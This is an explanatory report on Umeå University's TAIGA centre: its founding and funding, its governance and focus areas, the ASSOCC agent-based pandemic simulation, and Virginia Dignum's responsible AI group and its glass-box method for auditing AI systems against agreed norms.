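# TAIGA, Umeå University's Centre for Transdisciplinary AI, and the Responsible AI Group

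## What TAIGA is and how it was founded

TAIGA, the Centre for Transdisciplinary AI, is a research centre at Umeå University in northern Sweden. It serves all the university's faculties by providing places to meet, running seminars and conferences, helping researchers find collaborators and funding some small projects. The university set it up at the start of 2022 and opened it with a conference that October. The name is short for "Transdisciplinary AI for the Good of All", and the centre's motto is "AI for the good of all".

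In transdisciplinary research, researchers from several disciplines, often with people outside the university, frame and study a problem together. TAIGA's disciplines include computing science, medicine, law, philosophy, education and art. The centre has eight standing focus areas, including "AI in Health and Medicine" and "AI and Art", and it added four broader themes in 2025. It can draw on a large university, with around 42,600 students and 4,500 employees (Umeå University, 2026).

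Professors Frank Dignum and Virginia Dignum recur in TAIGA's history. Frank Dignum, the founding director, works on socially aware AI, computer models that represent norms, values and social conventions. Virginia Dignum works on responsible AI, the view that the people and institutions who build and use AI must answer for its effects. She leads the AI Policy Lab, a neighbouring unit at Umeå that researches and advises on AI governance.

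### Two decisions in June 2019

The money and people behind TAIGA trace back to two announcements made a week apart. On 4 June 2019, the Wallenberg foundations launched WASP-HS, a ten-year research programme on AI's effects on society, and chose Umeå as its host. The foundations are a group of Swedish charities that had given about SEK 33 billion in grants since 1917, and they committed up to SEK 660 million to the programme. The "HS" stands for humanities and society. An older programme, WASP (the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program), funds technical research, while WASP-HS covers the ethical, economic, legal and social aspects. The two programmes work closely together but run independently.

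Umeå University (2019) described plans for at least ten new research teams, twelve visiting professors and a graduate school with up to 70 doctoral students. Kerstin Sahlin, a professor of public management at Uppsala, became scientific director and Virginia Dignum research director. Dignum had come to Sweden as one of the first professors WASP recruited, and the university cited her presence as one of the main reasons for basing the programme in Umeå.

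WASP-HS is a national programme, so its funding also went to universities other than Umeå, the host. *Funding for research clusters in AI to understand AI's societal impact* (Berndt, 2025) reported on a later round in which five research clusters shared just over SEK 142 million over five years. Umeå leads one of the clusters, and Södertörn and Örebro universities each lead another. Hosting mainly gave Umeå a coordinating role and a reason to build up its own research on AI outside computing.

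For that reason, on 11 June the University Board set aside SEK 100 million of the university's own funds for research on AI and autonomous systems from 2020 to 2029. Half went to the Faculty of Science and Technology to build up AI research at the Department of Computing Science, according to Umeå University's *Investing SEK 100 million in AI* (2019). The Board reserved the other SEK 50 million for applied AI research at all faculties, and TAIGA grew out of that half.

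### The 2021 strategy

The university had not yet decided how to spend the SEK 50 million in cross-faculty money. The Vice-Chancellor, who heads the university, asked an advisory council on AI, as its first task, to propose a strategic direction for the money. Under Umeå University's *Instruktion för Rådet för artificiell intelligens och autonoma system* (2020), the council had eight members: a chair from the university's leadership, one representative of each of the four faculties, two external members and a student.

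Accounts differ slightly on who approved the university's AI strategy. According to the university's publicity for the 2022 opening, the University Board approved a strategy for a university-wide "ecosystem" of AI research in the autumn of 2021. The minutes in Umeå University's *Riktad satsning inom området artificiell intelligens* (2021), which are the better evidence, record that the council presented its proposal to the Board in June and clarified some points in September, and that the Vice-Chancellor, Hans Adolfsson, adopted it on 5 October. They also show that the strategy governs only the cross-faculty half of the investment, though its goals cover the whole university.

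Under those goals, by 2030 every faculty should have the skills and equipment to do AI-related research and teaching, and some of Umeå's research groups should rank among the world's leading ones. The university should also advise policymakers, work with partners in the region and abroad, and have a recognised interdisciplinary profile. The council interpreted "applied AI research" broadly, to include technical applications, the effects of AI on individuals, organisations and culture, and different views of what AI is. Legal scholars and artists who never build an AI system can therefore qualify for the funding.

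The council thought that researchers across the university needed somewhere to turn for help, ideas and informal contact, and that a centre was the natural way to provide this. The centre would help doctoral students and researchers write applications and find partners, give companies and public bodies a single point of contact, and make Umeå more visible when it applied for large grants. The council added that the centre should not compete with Umeå's existing AI laboratories and centres.

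The strategy also provided for open calls for seed and project money, and for part-funding of doctoral students, postdocs and assistant professors. Besides saving money, part-funding was meant to commit departments to the positions by having them pay a share of the salaries. The council worried about what would happen when the ten years ended, and wanted a programme that did not depend on a few individuals.

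Adolfsson established the centre on 21 December 2021, with effect from 1 January 2022. Under its current rules, set out in Umeå University's *Instruktion för Centrum för transdisciplinär AI* (2023), the centre is responsible for the cross-faculty part of the AI investment. Its more general duties are to connect existing projects, offer meeting places and support, maintain networks in Sweden and abroad, and take part in public debate and policy work on AI.

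### The opening conference

TAIGA had formally existed for almost ten months when it opened to the public with a conference on 26–28 October 2022. The conference was called "AI for Good?", and the programme partly reflected that question by mixing showcase talks with sessions critical of AI.

Umeå University's press release *AI for Good?* listed three visiting computer scientists as the main speakers. Milind Tambe of Harvard was to speak about using AI to improve women's health internationally. Ana Paiva of the University of Lisbon was to speak about social robots and chatbots, and how to build sociability and collaboration into them. Paul Lukowicz of the German Research Center for AI, who coordinated what the university called Europe's largest AI research network, was to speak about human-centred AI.

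Virginia Dignum chaired the panel on the future of work, which had seats for the clothing company H&M, the mining company Boliden, the health service, workforce researchers and Umeå Municipality. *AI for good?*, a notice from the British doctoral training centre ART-AI, lists Linda Leopold, H&M's head of responsible AI and data, as the company's panellist. Ele Carpenter, a professor at the Umeå School of Architecture, chaired a second panel on the aesthetics and politics of AI. Its speakers were a professor of museum studies from Glasgow and the artist Marion Carré, who also runs the company Ask Mona. The talk by Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation and management in Denmark, was on whether firms will still need top managers if AI makes faster and more logical decisions.

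Alongside these, the organisers arranged round tables, a student hackathon and an exhibition of companies' AI products. One round table dealt with the need for critical research on very large data sets, data protection law and the meeting of human judgement with AI. Skeidsvoll's *AI for the Good of All?* also listed IKEA, Zalando and the consultancy Sogeti among the companies due to take part. Anyone interested in AI could attend.

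The stated aims were partly scientific and partly about reputation. In June, Umeå University's *Registration open for the conference AI for good* presented TAIGA as a way to develop new approaches to problems such as climate change and migration. Frank Dignum spoke of consolidating Umeå's international standing in AI. Katrine Riklund, the Pro Vice-Chancellor, expected TAIGA to be a hub for collaboration inside the university and abroad that could take on questions otherwise out of reach.

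Frank Dignum made the case for the centre more fully in the abstract of a guest lecture, University of Bergen's *TAIGA*. He argued that the AI of the day works when the task is to sort things into classes and there are huge amounts of data to learn from. Climate change, pandemics and migration are not problems of that kind, he argued, so AI can help with them only if all the relevant disciplines contribute and if people, rather than data about people, are at the centre. His description of AI is dated, since general-purpose models now do far more than classify, but his case for involving other disciplines and focusing on people doesn't depend on it. A more capable model still doesn't settle whose aims a migration policy should serve, and computer scientists have no special authority on that question.

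### Who runs TAIGA

A steering group sets the centre's direction, and a director runs it from day to day. The Vice-Chancellor appoints both. The director normally serves a renewable four-year term and answers to the steering group for the centre's work and to the head of the Department of Computing Science for its administration. The steering group decides on the plan and budget each year and must meet at least once a term. Its chair comes from the university's leadership, each of the four faculties nominates one member, and the other two members are a student and someone from outside the university. That makes seven members, although the rules specify eight, a figure that may be left over from the old eight-member advisory council.

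TAIGA has no employees of its own. Under the rules Umeå University set, everyone who works for the centre holds a post in a department or other unit and takes part by agreement. The people who run TAIGA therefore have other jobs, and the centre's work depends heavily on how much time their departments let them give it.

Frank Dignum was the first director. He took his doctorate in Amsterdam in 1989, worked in Swaziland, Portugal and the Netherlands, and came to Umeå in 2019 to a Wallenberg chair in socially aware AI. In the autumn of 2024 Markus Naarttijärvi, a professor of law, was interim director, according to Umeå University's *AI and Wicked Problems* (2024), a report on a symposium that TAIGA held that October. A year later Frank Dignum was back. The programme for the centre's annual event in November 2025, Umeå University's *TAIGA Days*, has him as director and Eva Mårell-Olsson, who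 studies digital technology in education, as co-director. Loïs Vanhée, whose research is on "anxiety-sensitive" AI, also has the title of co-director in the centre's staff list, Umeå University's *Centre for Transdiciplinary AI*. (The misspelling is official: the Vice-Chancellor's instruction fixes the English name in that form.)

On 4 December 2026, the centre's front page, Umeå University's *TAIGA*, listed only two people under "Management": Anngelica Kristoferqvist and Henry Lopez Vega. Neither appears to be the director. Kristoferqvist is the project manager. According to Umeå University's *Anngelica Kristoferqvist*, she prepares matters for decision, supports the coordinators and leadership, and organises and follows up the centre's activities. Lopez Vega is an associate professor of business administration who coordinates TAIGA's AI seminars. His staff directory entry, Umeå University's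 *Henry Lopez Vega*, lists his post at the centre only as "other position".

Frank Dignum's staff page, Umeå University's *Frank Dignum*, still listed him as director in mid-November 2026. Most likely, he remains in charge and the front page lists the people to contact. In October 2023, the centre's research page, Umeå University's *Research*, similarly listed Kristoferqvist as the only contact but Frank Dignum as head of the work. However, his staff page may not reflect a recent change of director.

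### Becoming an associate

Most people who belong to TAIGA are associates. Joining is free and, according to Umeå University's *Join TAIGA*, open to anyone in any field who is interested in a transdisciplinary approach to AI for the good of all. Researchers register online and indicate which focus areas particularly interest them. The centre then lists them under those areas on a public page, Umeå University's *TAIGA Associates*, which includes some people from outside Umeå.

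In return, associates get access to the centre's network of researchers, institutes, companies and public services, invitations to its seminars and conferences, and news of jobs and funding calls. They can also apply for TAIGA's own project funding. One call, announced in Umeå University's *TAIGA Opens Seed funding proposals for advancing Transdisciplinary AI Research*, closed in April 2025 and required each project to combine knowledge or methods from at least two disciplines.

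The scheme has no minimum work requirement, so the length of the list is a poor measure of how much research the centre produces. The list is more useful as a directory, where a lawyer who wants to work with a roboticist can find one who has already expressed an interest.

### The budget, and the claim to be unique

Umeå University's published resource allocation gives SEK 8 million a year in 2026 and 2027 to "Artificial intelligence, university-wide". This is very probably the money that TAIGA manages, because the centre's governing rules make it responsible for spending the cross-faculty part of the AI investment. The allocation has no separate line for TAIGA, and it does not show how much of the money goes to running the centre and how much to research projects and posts.

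The SEK 8 million is more than the SEK 5 million a year that the original SEK 50 million would provide if spread evenly. A slow start may explain the difference, since the centre did not exist for the first two years of the programme, but the plan contains no explanation. The sum is only about 0.6 per cent of the university's expected research funding of SEK 1,381 million in 2027. The rules also require TAIGA to seek outside grants and contributions from its partners.

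The centre's mandate is also temporary and runs to the end of 2027. An application to continue must reach the Vice-Chancellor by 1 May that year and be based on an evaluation, which the rules scheduled for 2025. In June 2026 the university was still evaluating its university-wide centres as a group. Under its strategic plan, it has until 2029 to finish, after which the leadership will decide whether to extend, reform or phase out each initiative.

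In publicity for TAIGA's opening in 2022, its director, Frank Dignum, called the centre "unique in the world" for the way it brings together researchers from different disciplines to develop AI that benefits society. He was promoting his own centre and named no other for comparison.

The general idea is no longer rare in Scandinavia. Aalborg University in Denmark has AI:X Labs, which Thomas Bak, the dean of its technical faculty, presented at the inauguration as a place for experiment and collaboration across disciplines that brings together research on AI and research that uses AI. He too stressed care and a focus on people. If TAIGA is unusual, it is probably because one small centre has a permanent place for so many fields, including art, law, management, medicine and robotics.

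TAIGA is certainly not unusual in scale. Uppsala University Future Institutes, a cross-disciplinary initiative that was due to start work in January 2026, has a budget of SEK 45 million for its first year and a planned SEK 67 million a year from 2027, according to Uppsala University (2025). That is more than eight times Umeå's university-wide AI budget line. Uppsala University's *We have a budget* (2026) lists AI as only one of several themes, alongside subjects such as the energy transition, so the two budgets are not strictly comparable. Uppsala's institutes also came later, so they are not evidence for or against TAIGA being unique in 2022.

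## What transdisciplinary AI means at TAIGA

*Addressing societal challenges using transdisciplinary research* (2020) defines "multidisciplinary", "interdisciplinary" and "transdisciplinary" differently, though people often use them interchangeably. In this policy study, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, examined 28 research projects.

In multidisciplinary research, researchers from several disciplines work on the same problem in parallel. They exchange knowledge but keep to their own methods and don't try to produce a shared theory. In interdisciplinary research, they work across subjects to create new knowledge together. Transdisciplinary research is interdisciplinary and also includes participants from outside the university, such as patients, companies or public authorities, who help choose the research questions and produce the knowledge.

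Healthcare in sparsely populated Arctic areas illustrates the differences. A TAIGA group took up this subject in February 2026 and noted that both health services and data are scarcer there, according to Umeå University's *AI and the Arctic* (2026). Suppose a village is three hours from the nearest hospital, and researchers want AI to help the local nurse decide which patients must travel. In a multidisciplinary project, a computer scientist might train a model on hospital records, a doctor might measure its accuracy and a lawyer might write about patient privacy, and each would publish separately.

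In an interdisciplinary project, the three would design one system together. The lawyer might set limits on moving patient records, so the computer scientist would have to train the model without gathering them in one place. The doctor might point out that the records leave out the villagers who never travelled to the hospital.

In a transdisciplinary project, the nurse, the villagers and the regional health authority would take part from the start. They might explain that the nurse already knows who should travel, and that the real problem is nurses leaving after a year. The researchers might then study staffing instead, or drop the AI altogether. Outsiders can change the question only if they join before the researchers settle on it, so a public lecture about the finished system wouldn't make the project transdisciplinary.

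TAIGA uses the word more loosely. Its 2025 call for seed projects asked for at least two disciplines, which an interdisciplinary project would satisfy. Its page for the Social AI focus area refers to the university's "internal capacity for transdisciplinary collaboration", although collaboration inside a university isn't enough under the OECD's definition. Researchers also use both terms in varying ways, as *Value landscapes in interdisciplinary and transdisciplinary research and assessment*, a 2026 article, acknowledges.

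### Frank Dignum's argument

In his University of Bergen lecture, Frank Dignum argued that machine learning suits only classification, that society's main challenges are not classification problems, and that AI therefore needs every discipline and a focus on people. He probably gave the lecture in 2022. The abstract has no date, but the University of Bergen's *Seminars about artificial intelligence* lists the lecture just before a seminar on 4 October. He also gave a talk called "Transdisciplinary AI" in Umeå in April 2022, according to Umeå University's *FEK seminar series* (2022).

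His claim about machine learning was too narrow even in 2022, when such systems could already write text and play games. AI has since moved further beyond classification in any ordinary sense. For example, in October 2026, Umeå University announced on TAIGA's front page that it was joining ASCLEPIUS, a €20 million EU project to develop AI assistants that reduce paperwork and help doctors and patients communicate.

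Language models do classify in a technical sense. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text to pick the next fragment of a word from a fixed list, so Frank Dignum's description of the training still fits fairly well. But systems trained this way can do much more than he allowed.

His claim about society's challenges is more convincing. Some problems in a pandemic are classification problems, such as spotting an infection on a scan, but deciding whether to close schools is not. Even with a perfect forecast of infections, a government would still have to decide how much loneliness among old people to accept in return for fewer deaths.

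AI doesn't necessarily need every discipline. If AI could only classify, specialists would have to supply everything else, but a general-purpose model trained on legal, medical and sociological texts can supply much of it. Specialists still have to check its answers, especially against unwritten knowledge. Which specialists a project needs depends on the problem.

Disciplines also can't settle whose aims a system should serve, which is a matter for the people it affects and those who govern them. The Bergen abstract mentions disciplines but not participants from outside the university, so by the OECD's definition Frank Dignum was arguing for interdisciplinary AI. He didn't make the stronger case for transdisciplinary research there, which is that outsiders, unlike experts, have a say in a system's aims.

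Another reason to put people, rather than data about them, at the centre is that records show how people behaved under the old rules, and a new rule may change their behaviour. A researcher who models why people act can at least ask how they would respond to it. In the abstract of another talk, at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Frank Dignum complained that people confuse AI with machine learning and argued that other techniques suit society's big challenges better. His own field, socially aware AI, supplies some of those techniques, so he had an interest in the conclusion.

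Language models have since blurred his contrast between people and data. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) cites a series of projects that use language models to play the people in a simulated society. One of them, SocioVerse, draws on a pool of 10 million real users. Its designers put simulated people at the centre, built from data about real ones. Experiments are needed to test whether such simulated people would react to an unfamiliar policy as real people do.

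### Wicked problems

Disagreement over aims also makes a problem "wicked". TAIGA held a symposium on wicked problems and AI on 17–18 October 2024. Johanna Lönngren, who studies science and engineering education at Umeå, opened it with a talk on the concept. According to Umeå University, she described wicked problems as complex and uncertain dilemmas in which values and interests conflict. People therefore can't agree on how to define the problem or on what would count as a good response. Deciding whether a region should spend its money on a long bridge may well be a wicked problem, whereas building the bridge is difficult but not wicked in this sense, since everyone can agree on whether it stands.

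The speakers treated AI as both a cause of such problems and a possible help with them, according to TAIGA's programme, *Wicked problems & AI* (2024). Jannice Käll, a sociologist of law from Lund, discussed how automating the state can relieve some kinds of vulnerability and create others. Nina Khairova, a computational linguist at Umeå, spoke on using AI to counter disinformation about the war between Russia and Ukraine. The second day, on the university's Arts Campus, was about generated art. The artist Alexandra Daisy Ginsberg presented *Machine Auguries*, an exhibition that simulates natural sounds.

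Kalle Grill, an Umeå philosopher, asked whether people would want a machine that promoted human interests as well as possible. People sometimes choose against their own good, because they value something else more or because they are mistaken about what is good for them. Grill held that such choices still deserve respect. Even a machine that knew everyone's interests perfectly would have to choose between promoting those interests and respecting people's choices, which illustrates why more data doesn't solve a wicked problem.

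Markus Naarttijärvi, then the interim director, remarked that AI can itself be seen as a wicked problem. This is convincing for the governance of AI, because people disagree over whether the main danger is unemployment, surveillance, concentrated power or loss of control, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Many narrower questions about AI, such as whether a program reads X-rays accurately, are not wicked problems.

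Naarttijärvi added that wicked problems are by definition so complex that they basically require transdisciplinary approaches, and TAIGA's programme defined them similarly. This makes the argument for the centre circular, because calling AI a wicked problem then assumes that it needs transdisciplinary research, which is what TAIGA has to show. Lönngren's definition avoids this because it leaves open which kind of research works best.

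### ASSOCC: simulating an epidemic

The best worked example of Frank Dignum's approach is ASSOCC, the Agent-based Social Simulation of the Coronavirus Crisis, which is older than TAIGA. His team launched it in March 2020 (Söderbergh, 2020, *New tool exploring different paths the corona pandemic may take*). About 20 researchers worked on it without funding, according to Delta, the magazine of Delft University of Technology. An agent-based simulation contains many simulated people, or agents, who each act on their own needs and circumstances, and the modellers watch what happens to the whole population.

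Standard epidemic models instead divide the population into groups, such as susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered, and estimate how fast people move between them. A modeller can represent school closures by lowering the infection rate. But parents might leave their children with grandparents or take turns looking after each other's children, and infections could then rise. *Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the corovanvirus [sic] pandemic* (Frank Dignum, Davidsson and colleagues, 2020) argued that modellers can include such reactions in the rate, but then can't see the causes. ASSOCC kept a standard model for the course of the disease and added simulated people who react to policies such as school closures.

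Each agent had five needs: safety, belonging, self-esteem, autonomy and survival. Survival here mainly meant rest during illness. In *Agent-based social simulations for health crises response*, Tucker and Lorig (2024) compare each need to a water tank that slowly drains until the agent does something to refill it. The simulated day had four phases, and agents generally acted on an important need that was running low.

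The team derived these needs from two psychological theories. In Shalom Schwartz's theory, everyone shares the same basic values but ranks them differently. David McClelland's theory has four motives: achievement, affiliation, avoidance of unfamiliar situations, and power. The team understood power as being able to manage alone. In the published version of the paper, belonging stands for the affiliation motive and values that include concern for others, while autonomy stands for the power motive and the value of self-direction. The team left out achievement because long-term aims such as education and wealth didn't matter for its questions.

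Much of the behaviour came from conflicts between needs. An agent's need for food was fully met when it had two weeks' supplies at home, but it had to go out and risk infection to restock. Lockdown reduced agents' autonomy, and an agent with too little autonomy might break the rules unless its need to comply prevented this.

In one experiment, the team simulated a town of about 330 agents 40 times. Schools closed at the first detected infection, and at least one adult stayed home with the children. The team compared this with a policy under which adults worked from home while children still went to school. Infections peaked after about ten days, at around 210 agents with schools closed and 215 with home working. Deaths numbered 80 and 78 respectively. Frank Dignum and colleagues judged these differences insignificant, but reported that both peaks were higher than in the baseline simulation.

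They traced the rise to weekends. Agents who had spent the week at home lacked company, so they went to non-essential shops and met people from other parts of the community. At work or school, they would have met much the same group every day.

This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence about real schools. Almost a quarter of the simulated town died, far more than Covid-19 killed in real towns, so the model is at best useful for comparing policies. Even that depends on where else the agents could go, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The results section lists closing restaurants as an extra measure that might have helped, but according to the conclusions, agents went to the shops because other leisure places had already closed.

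In another experiment, the team tracked money as well as infections. They imposed a lockdown at the first infection, much earlier than any real government could, and hardly anyone died. Non-essential shops survived only because the team let them postpone rent and loan payments. In one version, the simulated government paid the wages of people who worked in those shops. Private savings rose slightly because people had little to spend money on, but public reserves ran down quickly. Comparing the two versions shows this trade-off clearly, although the simulation had no online shopping.

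The team also tested contact-tracing apps. Tucker and Lorig report that wider use lowered the peak of infections, but that even moderate use had only a marginal effect because people moved their meetings from public to private places.

Frank Dignum and his co-authors said that ASSOCC avoids detailed predictions, helps politicians see what they are choosing between, and should complement epidemiological models rather than replace them. *Social Simulation for a Crisis* (2021), the book he edited on the project, adds that modellers must have a simulation ready within days and that decision-makers must be able to explain its results.

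In a publicity piece for the university, *Can AI prevent the effects of a pandemic?*, Wester (2021) wrote that the model had beaten conventional methods "in every way". The 2020 paper doesn't support this, as it contains no test of ASSOCC against a conventional model or against what later happened.

Decision-makers were also slow to use simulations of this kind. Tucker and Lorig describe a mismatch between the models and what officials needed to know. For example, many modellers simulated lockdown as everyone staying at home, while real lockdowns let people buy food and essential staff go to work. Tucker and Lorig want officials and others to help define the scenarios, which in the OECD's terms would make the research transdisciplinary. ASSOCC, which Lorig had worked on, drew on psychology, economics and epidemiology, but nothing in the 2020 paper suggests that officials helped design it.

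Later work in Frank Dignum's group has dealt with two of ASSOCC's limits, that it is hard for outsiders to use and that it runs slowly. Christian Kammler's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations* (2025), starts from the problem that people react to the same policy in very different ways. Its agents respond to a norm according to their needs, values and "social affordances", the actions that seem possible to them in a given situation. Decision-makers can change a norm while the simulation is running and watch the effects, according to *Social simulations will assist in the policymaking process* (Nordin, 2025).

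*Towards a Social Simulation Interaction Tool for Policy Makers*, an earlier study by Kammler, Frank Dignum and Wijermans (2024), suggests that this won't be enough by itself. It found that participants couldn't analyse norms in the abstract before conflicts arose in the simulation. The study listed what non-experts need to understand a conflict afterwards, and left analysis in advance to future research. That is a serious gap, because a policymaker would most like to foresee a conflict before choosing the rule.

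In *Dynamic Context-Sensitive Deliberation for Social Simulations*, another thesis from the group, Maarten Jensen (2025) made the agents' decisions 16 to 17 times faster. His agents use little information for routine decisions and consider more only when the situation requires it. Behaviour and infections followed similar curves to those in the original ASSOCC, and Jensen concluded that the model had kept its realism. The comparison shows only that the new version behaves similarly to the old one, whose realism was in doubt. The extra speed is still useful, since the original simulation had at most 2,500 agents.

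### Focus areas and themes

TAIGA organises its research into eight focus areas, with coordinators from the humanities, arts, behavioural sciences, medicine and technology.

| Focus area | Subject |
|---|---|
| AI in Health and Medicine | Human-centred techniques for current medical problems |
| Understanding (and explaining) AI | How people develop, control and introduce AI |
| Critical, Ethical, Legal, Social AI | AI in the light of ethical, legal and social values |
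| Embodied Interactive AI | New forms of human-centred interaction |
| AI Management | How to manage AI in practice |
| AI and Art | Political, ethical and aesthetic challenges of AI |
| Social Artificial Intelligence | Human-centred and socially aware systems |
| Education and AI | The use of AI systems from a teaching perspective |

In November 2025 the centre added four themes that cut across these areas. They were meant to "create more synergies" and let new groups take part, according to Umeå University's invitation to that month's TAIGA Days. They were also meant to give TAIGA a recognisable profile and connect it with the university's existing strengths.

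The Arctic theme covers remote healthcare, adaptation to climate change and language technology for minority languages. The theme on power and democracy is about who gains and loses influence through AI, including through AI policy. Researchers in the regional theme are to work on the needs of municipalities, companies and other organisations outside the university. The education theme has the most specific task, a roadmap for teaching AI at the university and in the region. It covers questions such as whether Umeå should start an interdisciplinary bachelor's degree in AI, what employers need their staff to know and who should pay.

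The themes suit joint research better than the focus areas do. Several focus areas, such as medicine, management and art, follow the lines of existing disciplines, so researchers can work in them while staying within their own discipline. The Arctic and regional themes concern places with problems that no single department covers. The OECD recommends that universities organise research around challenges in this way. The regional theme comes closest to transdisciplinary research in the OECD's sense, because it is the one TAIGA designed specifically to reach people outside the university.

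So far, though, there is more evidence of parallel work and conversation than of joint research. At the 2024 symposium, researchers gave separate talks and then joined a panel of about an hour. Umeå University's programme for the 2025 session on power also lists mostly separate talks, on law, design and AI policy, followed by a 45-minute discussion. The Arctic group's first meeting, three months later, consisted of introductions and a discussion of possible uses of AI. ASSOCC and the two theses are more substantial, but they came out of Frank Dignum's research group, and ASSOCC predates the centre.

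There are some signs of closer collaboration. One TAIGA postdoc works in both the law department and UmArts, the university's art research unit. Researchers from computing, law, art, sociology and philosophy attended a discussion in February 2025 on what transdisciplinary work requires and how to apply for seed money, according to Umeå University's *Open talk on transdisciplinary AI in Galaxen* (2025). TAIGA can also fund projects that the Arctic group's members agree on.

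Whether such contacts lead to joint research depends partly on incentives that TAIGA doesn't control. The OECD found that universities usually organise peer review and promotion by discipline, and reward publications and citations more than benefits to society. TAIGA has no employees of its own, so a lawyer who spends a year on a project with doctors and programmers still depends on the law department for promotion.

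## Responsible AI: Virginia Dignum's group and the AI Policy Lab

At Umeå, Virginia Dignum leads the AI Policy Lab and a research group on responsible AI in the Department of Computing Science. The group develops methods for designing and checking AI systems, and the newer lab works on policy.

Dignum grew up in Portugal and began working on AI in 1986, when her first job was to develop a system to help plan subsidised housing in Lisbon. The system once suggested giving a family a house where other people already lived, according to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Leading the way for ethical AI*. She received her doctorate from Utrecht in 2004 and has since served on AI expert panels for the EU, UNESCO and the UN.

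### The research group

In early 2019 the group was called Social and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and had funding from WASP, the Wallenberg programme for technical research, according to Dignum's web page at the time, *Virginia Dignum*. Umeå University's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* lists the group's four current lines of work. AI governance is about which laws and values AI systems should follow, and systems engineering is about how to build systems that follow them. The other two are formal models of how norms and organisations shape behaviour, and studies of how people negotiate with, trust and cooperate with machines.

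The wording of these lines has changed since 2019, when Virginia Dignum asked how machines could reason about moral questions and decide them. The question in the newer list is which moral and legal values "we want our systems to adhere to", which leaves the moral decisions to people.

The group's projects have included chatbots without bias, a mixed-reality aid for children with autism, Frank Dignum's epidemic simulation ASSOCC, and AEQUITAS, a 2022–2024 project on fair AI systems. Andrea Aler Tubella and Andreas Theodorou worked with both Dignums on the group's early methods. The group's recent publications include work by Rachele Carli, Tatjana Titareva and Jason Tucker, who also work at the AI Policy Lab, so the group and the lab now overlap heavily.

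### What responsible AI means

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019), which both Dignums co-wrote, defines responsible AI as human responsibility for developing AI in line with basic human values, so that people can flourish in a sustainable world. It argues that trustworthy AI needs the principles of accountability, responsibility and transparency. It explains only transparency in any detail, but the housing error in Lisbon can illustrate how people usually distinguish the three.

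Suppose the system suggested the house because an old register listed it as empty. Transparency means the housing office and the family can find out that the suggestion came from that register. Accountability means the office must explain its decision to the family, correct it and, if necessary, answer to a court. Transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, because an office could publish all its code and still refuse to correct the error. Responsibility is the wider duty of everyone involved to prevent such mistakes. The developers should have tested the system on outdated records, and an official should have checked the house before handing over the keys.

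The paper also divides the field by where ethics is applied. "Ethics by design" means building ethical reasoning into the system itself. "Ethics in design" covers engineering and regulatory methods for evaluating a system's effects. "Ethics for design" covers codes of conduct, standards and certification for the people who build and use AI. The group's best-documented method, the glass box, is mainly ethics in design.

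### The glass box

Aler Tubella and colleagues pointed out that AI systems can't always be made transparent. A system may be too complex to explain, its owner may have trade secrets to protect, and opening it up may expose private data. Companies and human officials are often opaque too, and society deals with this through contracts, audits and monitoring. The group proposed treating AI the same way, by checking a system's inputs and outputs without examining its internal workings.

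The method has two stages. In the interpretation stage, the people concerned choose a value, such as privacy, and agree on norms that count as respecting it in a particular context. They then turn each norm into requirements for the system's inputs and outputs. In the observation stage, they check whether the system meets those requirements, by formal proof, by simulation or by monitoring it while it runs. They also record which norm each requirement serves and which value each norm serves, so that anyone can later trace a check back to its purpose.

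The paper's main example is a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. For privacy, the norm could be that customers give the bank only the information they already give the tax agency. The requirement is then that no other personal data enters the system.

Fairness is harder because it has several meanings. Fairness between the bank and a customer could mean that the bank must grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are below 30 per cent of the customer's expected income. Fairness between customers could mean that they get the same decision if they are in the same five-year age bracket, their monthly incomes are within $100 of each other and their loans are within $5,000. A monitor can check the first rule one application at a time, but it has to compare many applications to check the second.

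The box can also be too strict or too lenient. A rule capping interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate works in normal times but becomes very hard to follow if that rate falls to zero. A cap two percentage points above the central bank's rate avoids this problem but might not guarantee much fairness.

According to the paper's abstract, a system inside the box is guaranteed to adhere to the value. The paper later describes the check as an approximation, which is more accurate because a monitor can establish only that the system meets the requirements, and these may express the value badly.

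### An invented hiring example

Aler Tubella and colleagues briefly mention a recruitment system as another case but give no figures. The example below uses an invented firm and invented numbers. The firm's AI system picks applicants for interview, and independent assessors have judged which applicants are qualified for the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
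| Shortlisted (all of them qualified) | 40 | 24 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 40% | 24% |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 80% | 80% |

The value is fairness, and the firm considers two norms. One is that men and women should have similar chances of an interview. A checkable version of this could require the women's shortlisting rate to be at least four-fifths of the men's. The men's rate is 40 per cent, so the women's must be at least 32 per cent. It is 24 per cent, so the system fails.

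The other norm is that equally qualified people should have similar chances. This could require the shortlisting rates for qualified men and qualified women to differ by no more than five percentage points. Both rates are 80 per cent, so the same shortlist passes this test. The firm can't simply add women until it passes both tests, because with 40 men on the list it would need 32 women to pass the four-fifths test, and only 30 are qualified.

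The four-fifths test is much easier to run, because the monitor needs only the applicants' gender and the shortlist. The other test also needs the assessors' judgements, which may themselves be biased. If the assessors undervalued experience that women more often have, more than 30 women were really qualified, and the system could pass this test while repeating the assessors' mistake.

To protect privacy, the firm might forbid names, photographs and gender as inputs, and the monitor could block any application that contains them. But the monitor can't compare men with women without data on applicants' gender, so somebody has to hold that data separately from the hiring system.

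### Who chooses the norm?

The example also illustrates the main objection to the method, which is that people disagree about which norm to use. The choice largely decides the result, since the same shortlist can pass one test and fail another, and the monitor can't determine which test the firm ought to use.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) raises this problem for a different framework, "Glassbox", which puts an explicit probabilistic model between the AI and its users. It asks who specifies the model, on what authority, and how experts resolve their disagreements. It also warns that people may defer more to a structured, auditable record than to a chatbot's bare answer, so a badly chosen rule could do more harm. The warning also applies to the 2019 method, because a rejected applicant may find it harder to argue with a firm that has a certificate of fairness.

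Aler Tubella and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They claimed only that their method makes the choice of mortgage norms explicit, so that people can see and dispute it, not that their own norms were the best. The method can also check the same system against several interpretations of a value. They wanted all stakeholders to help choose the values, and developers to document who took part and how.

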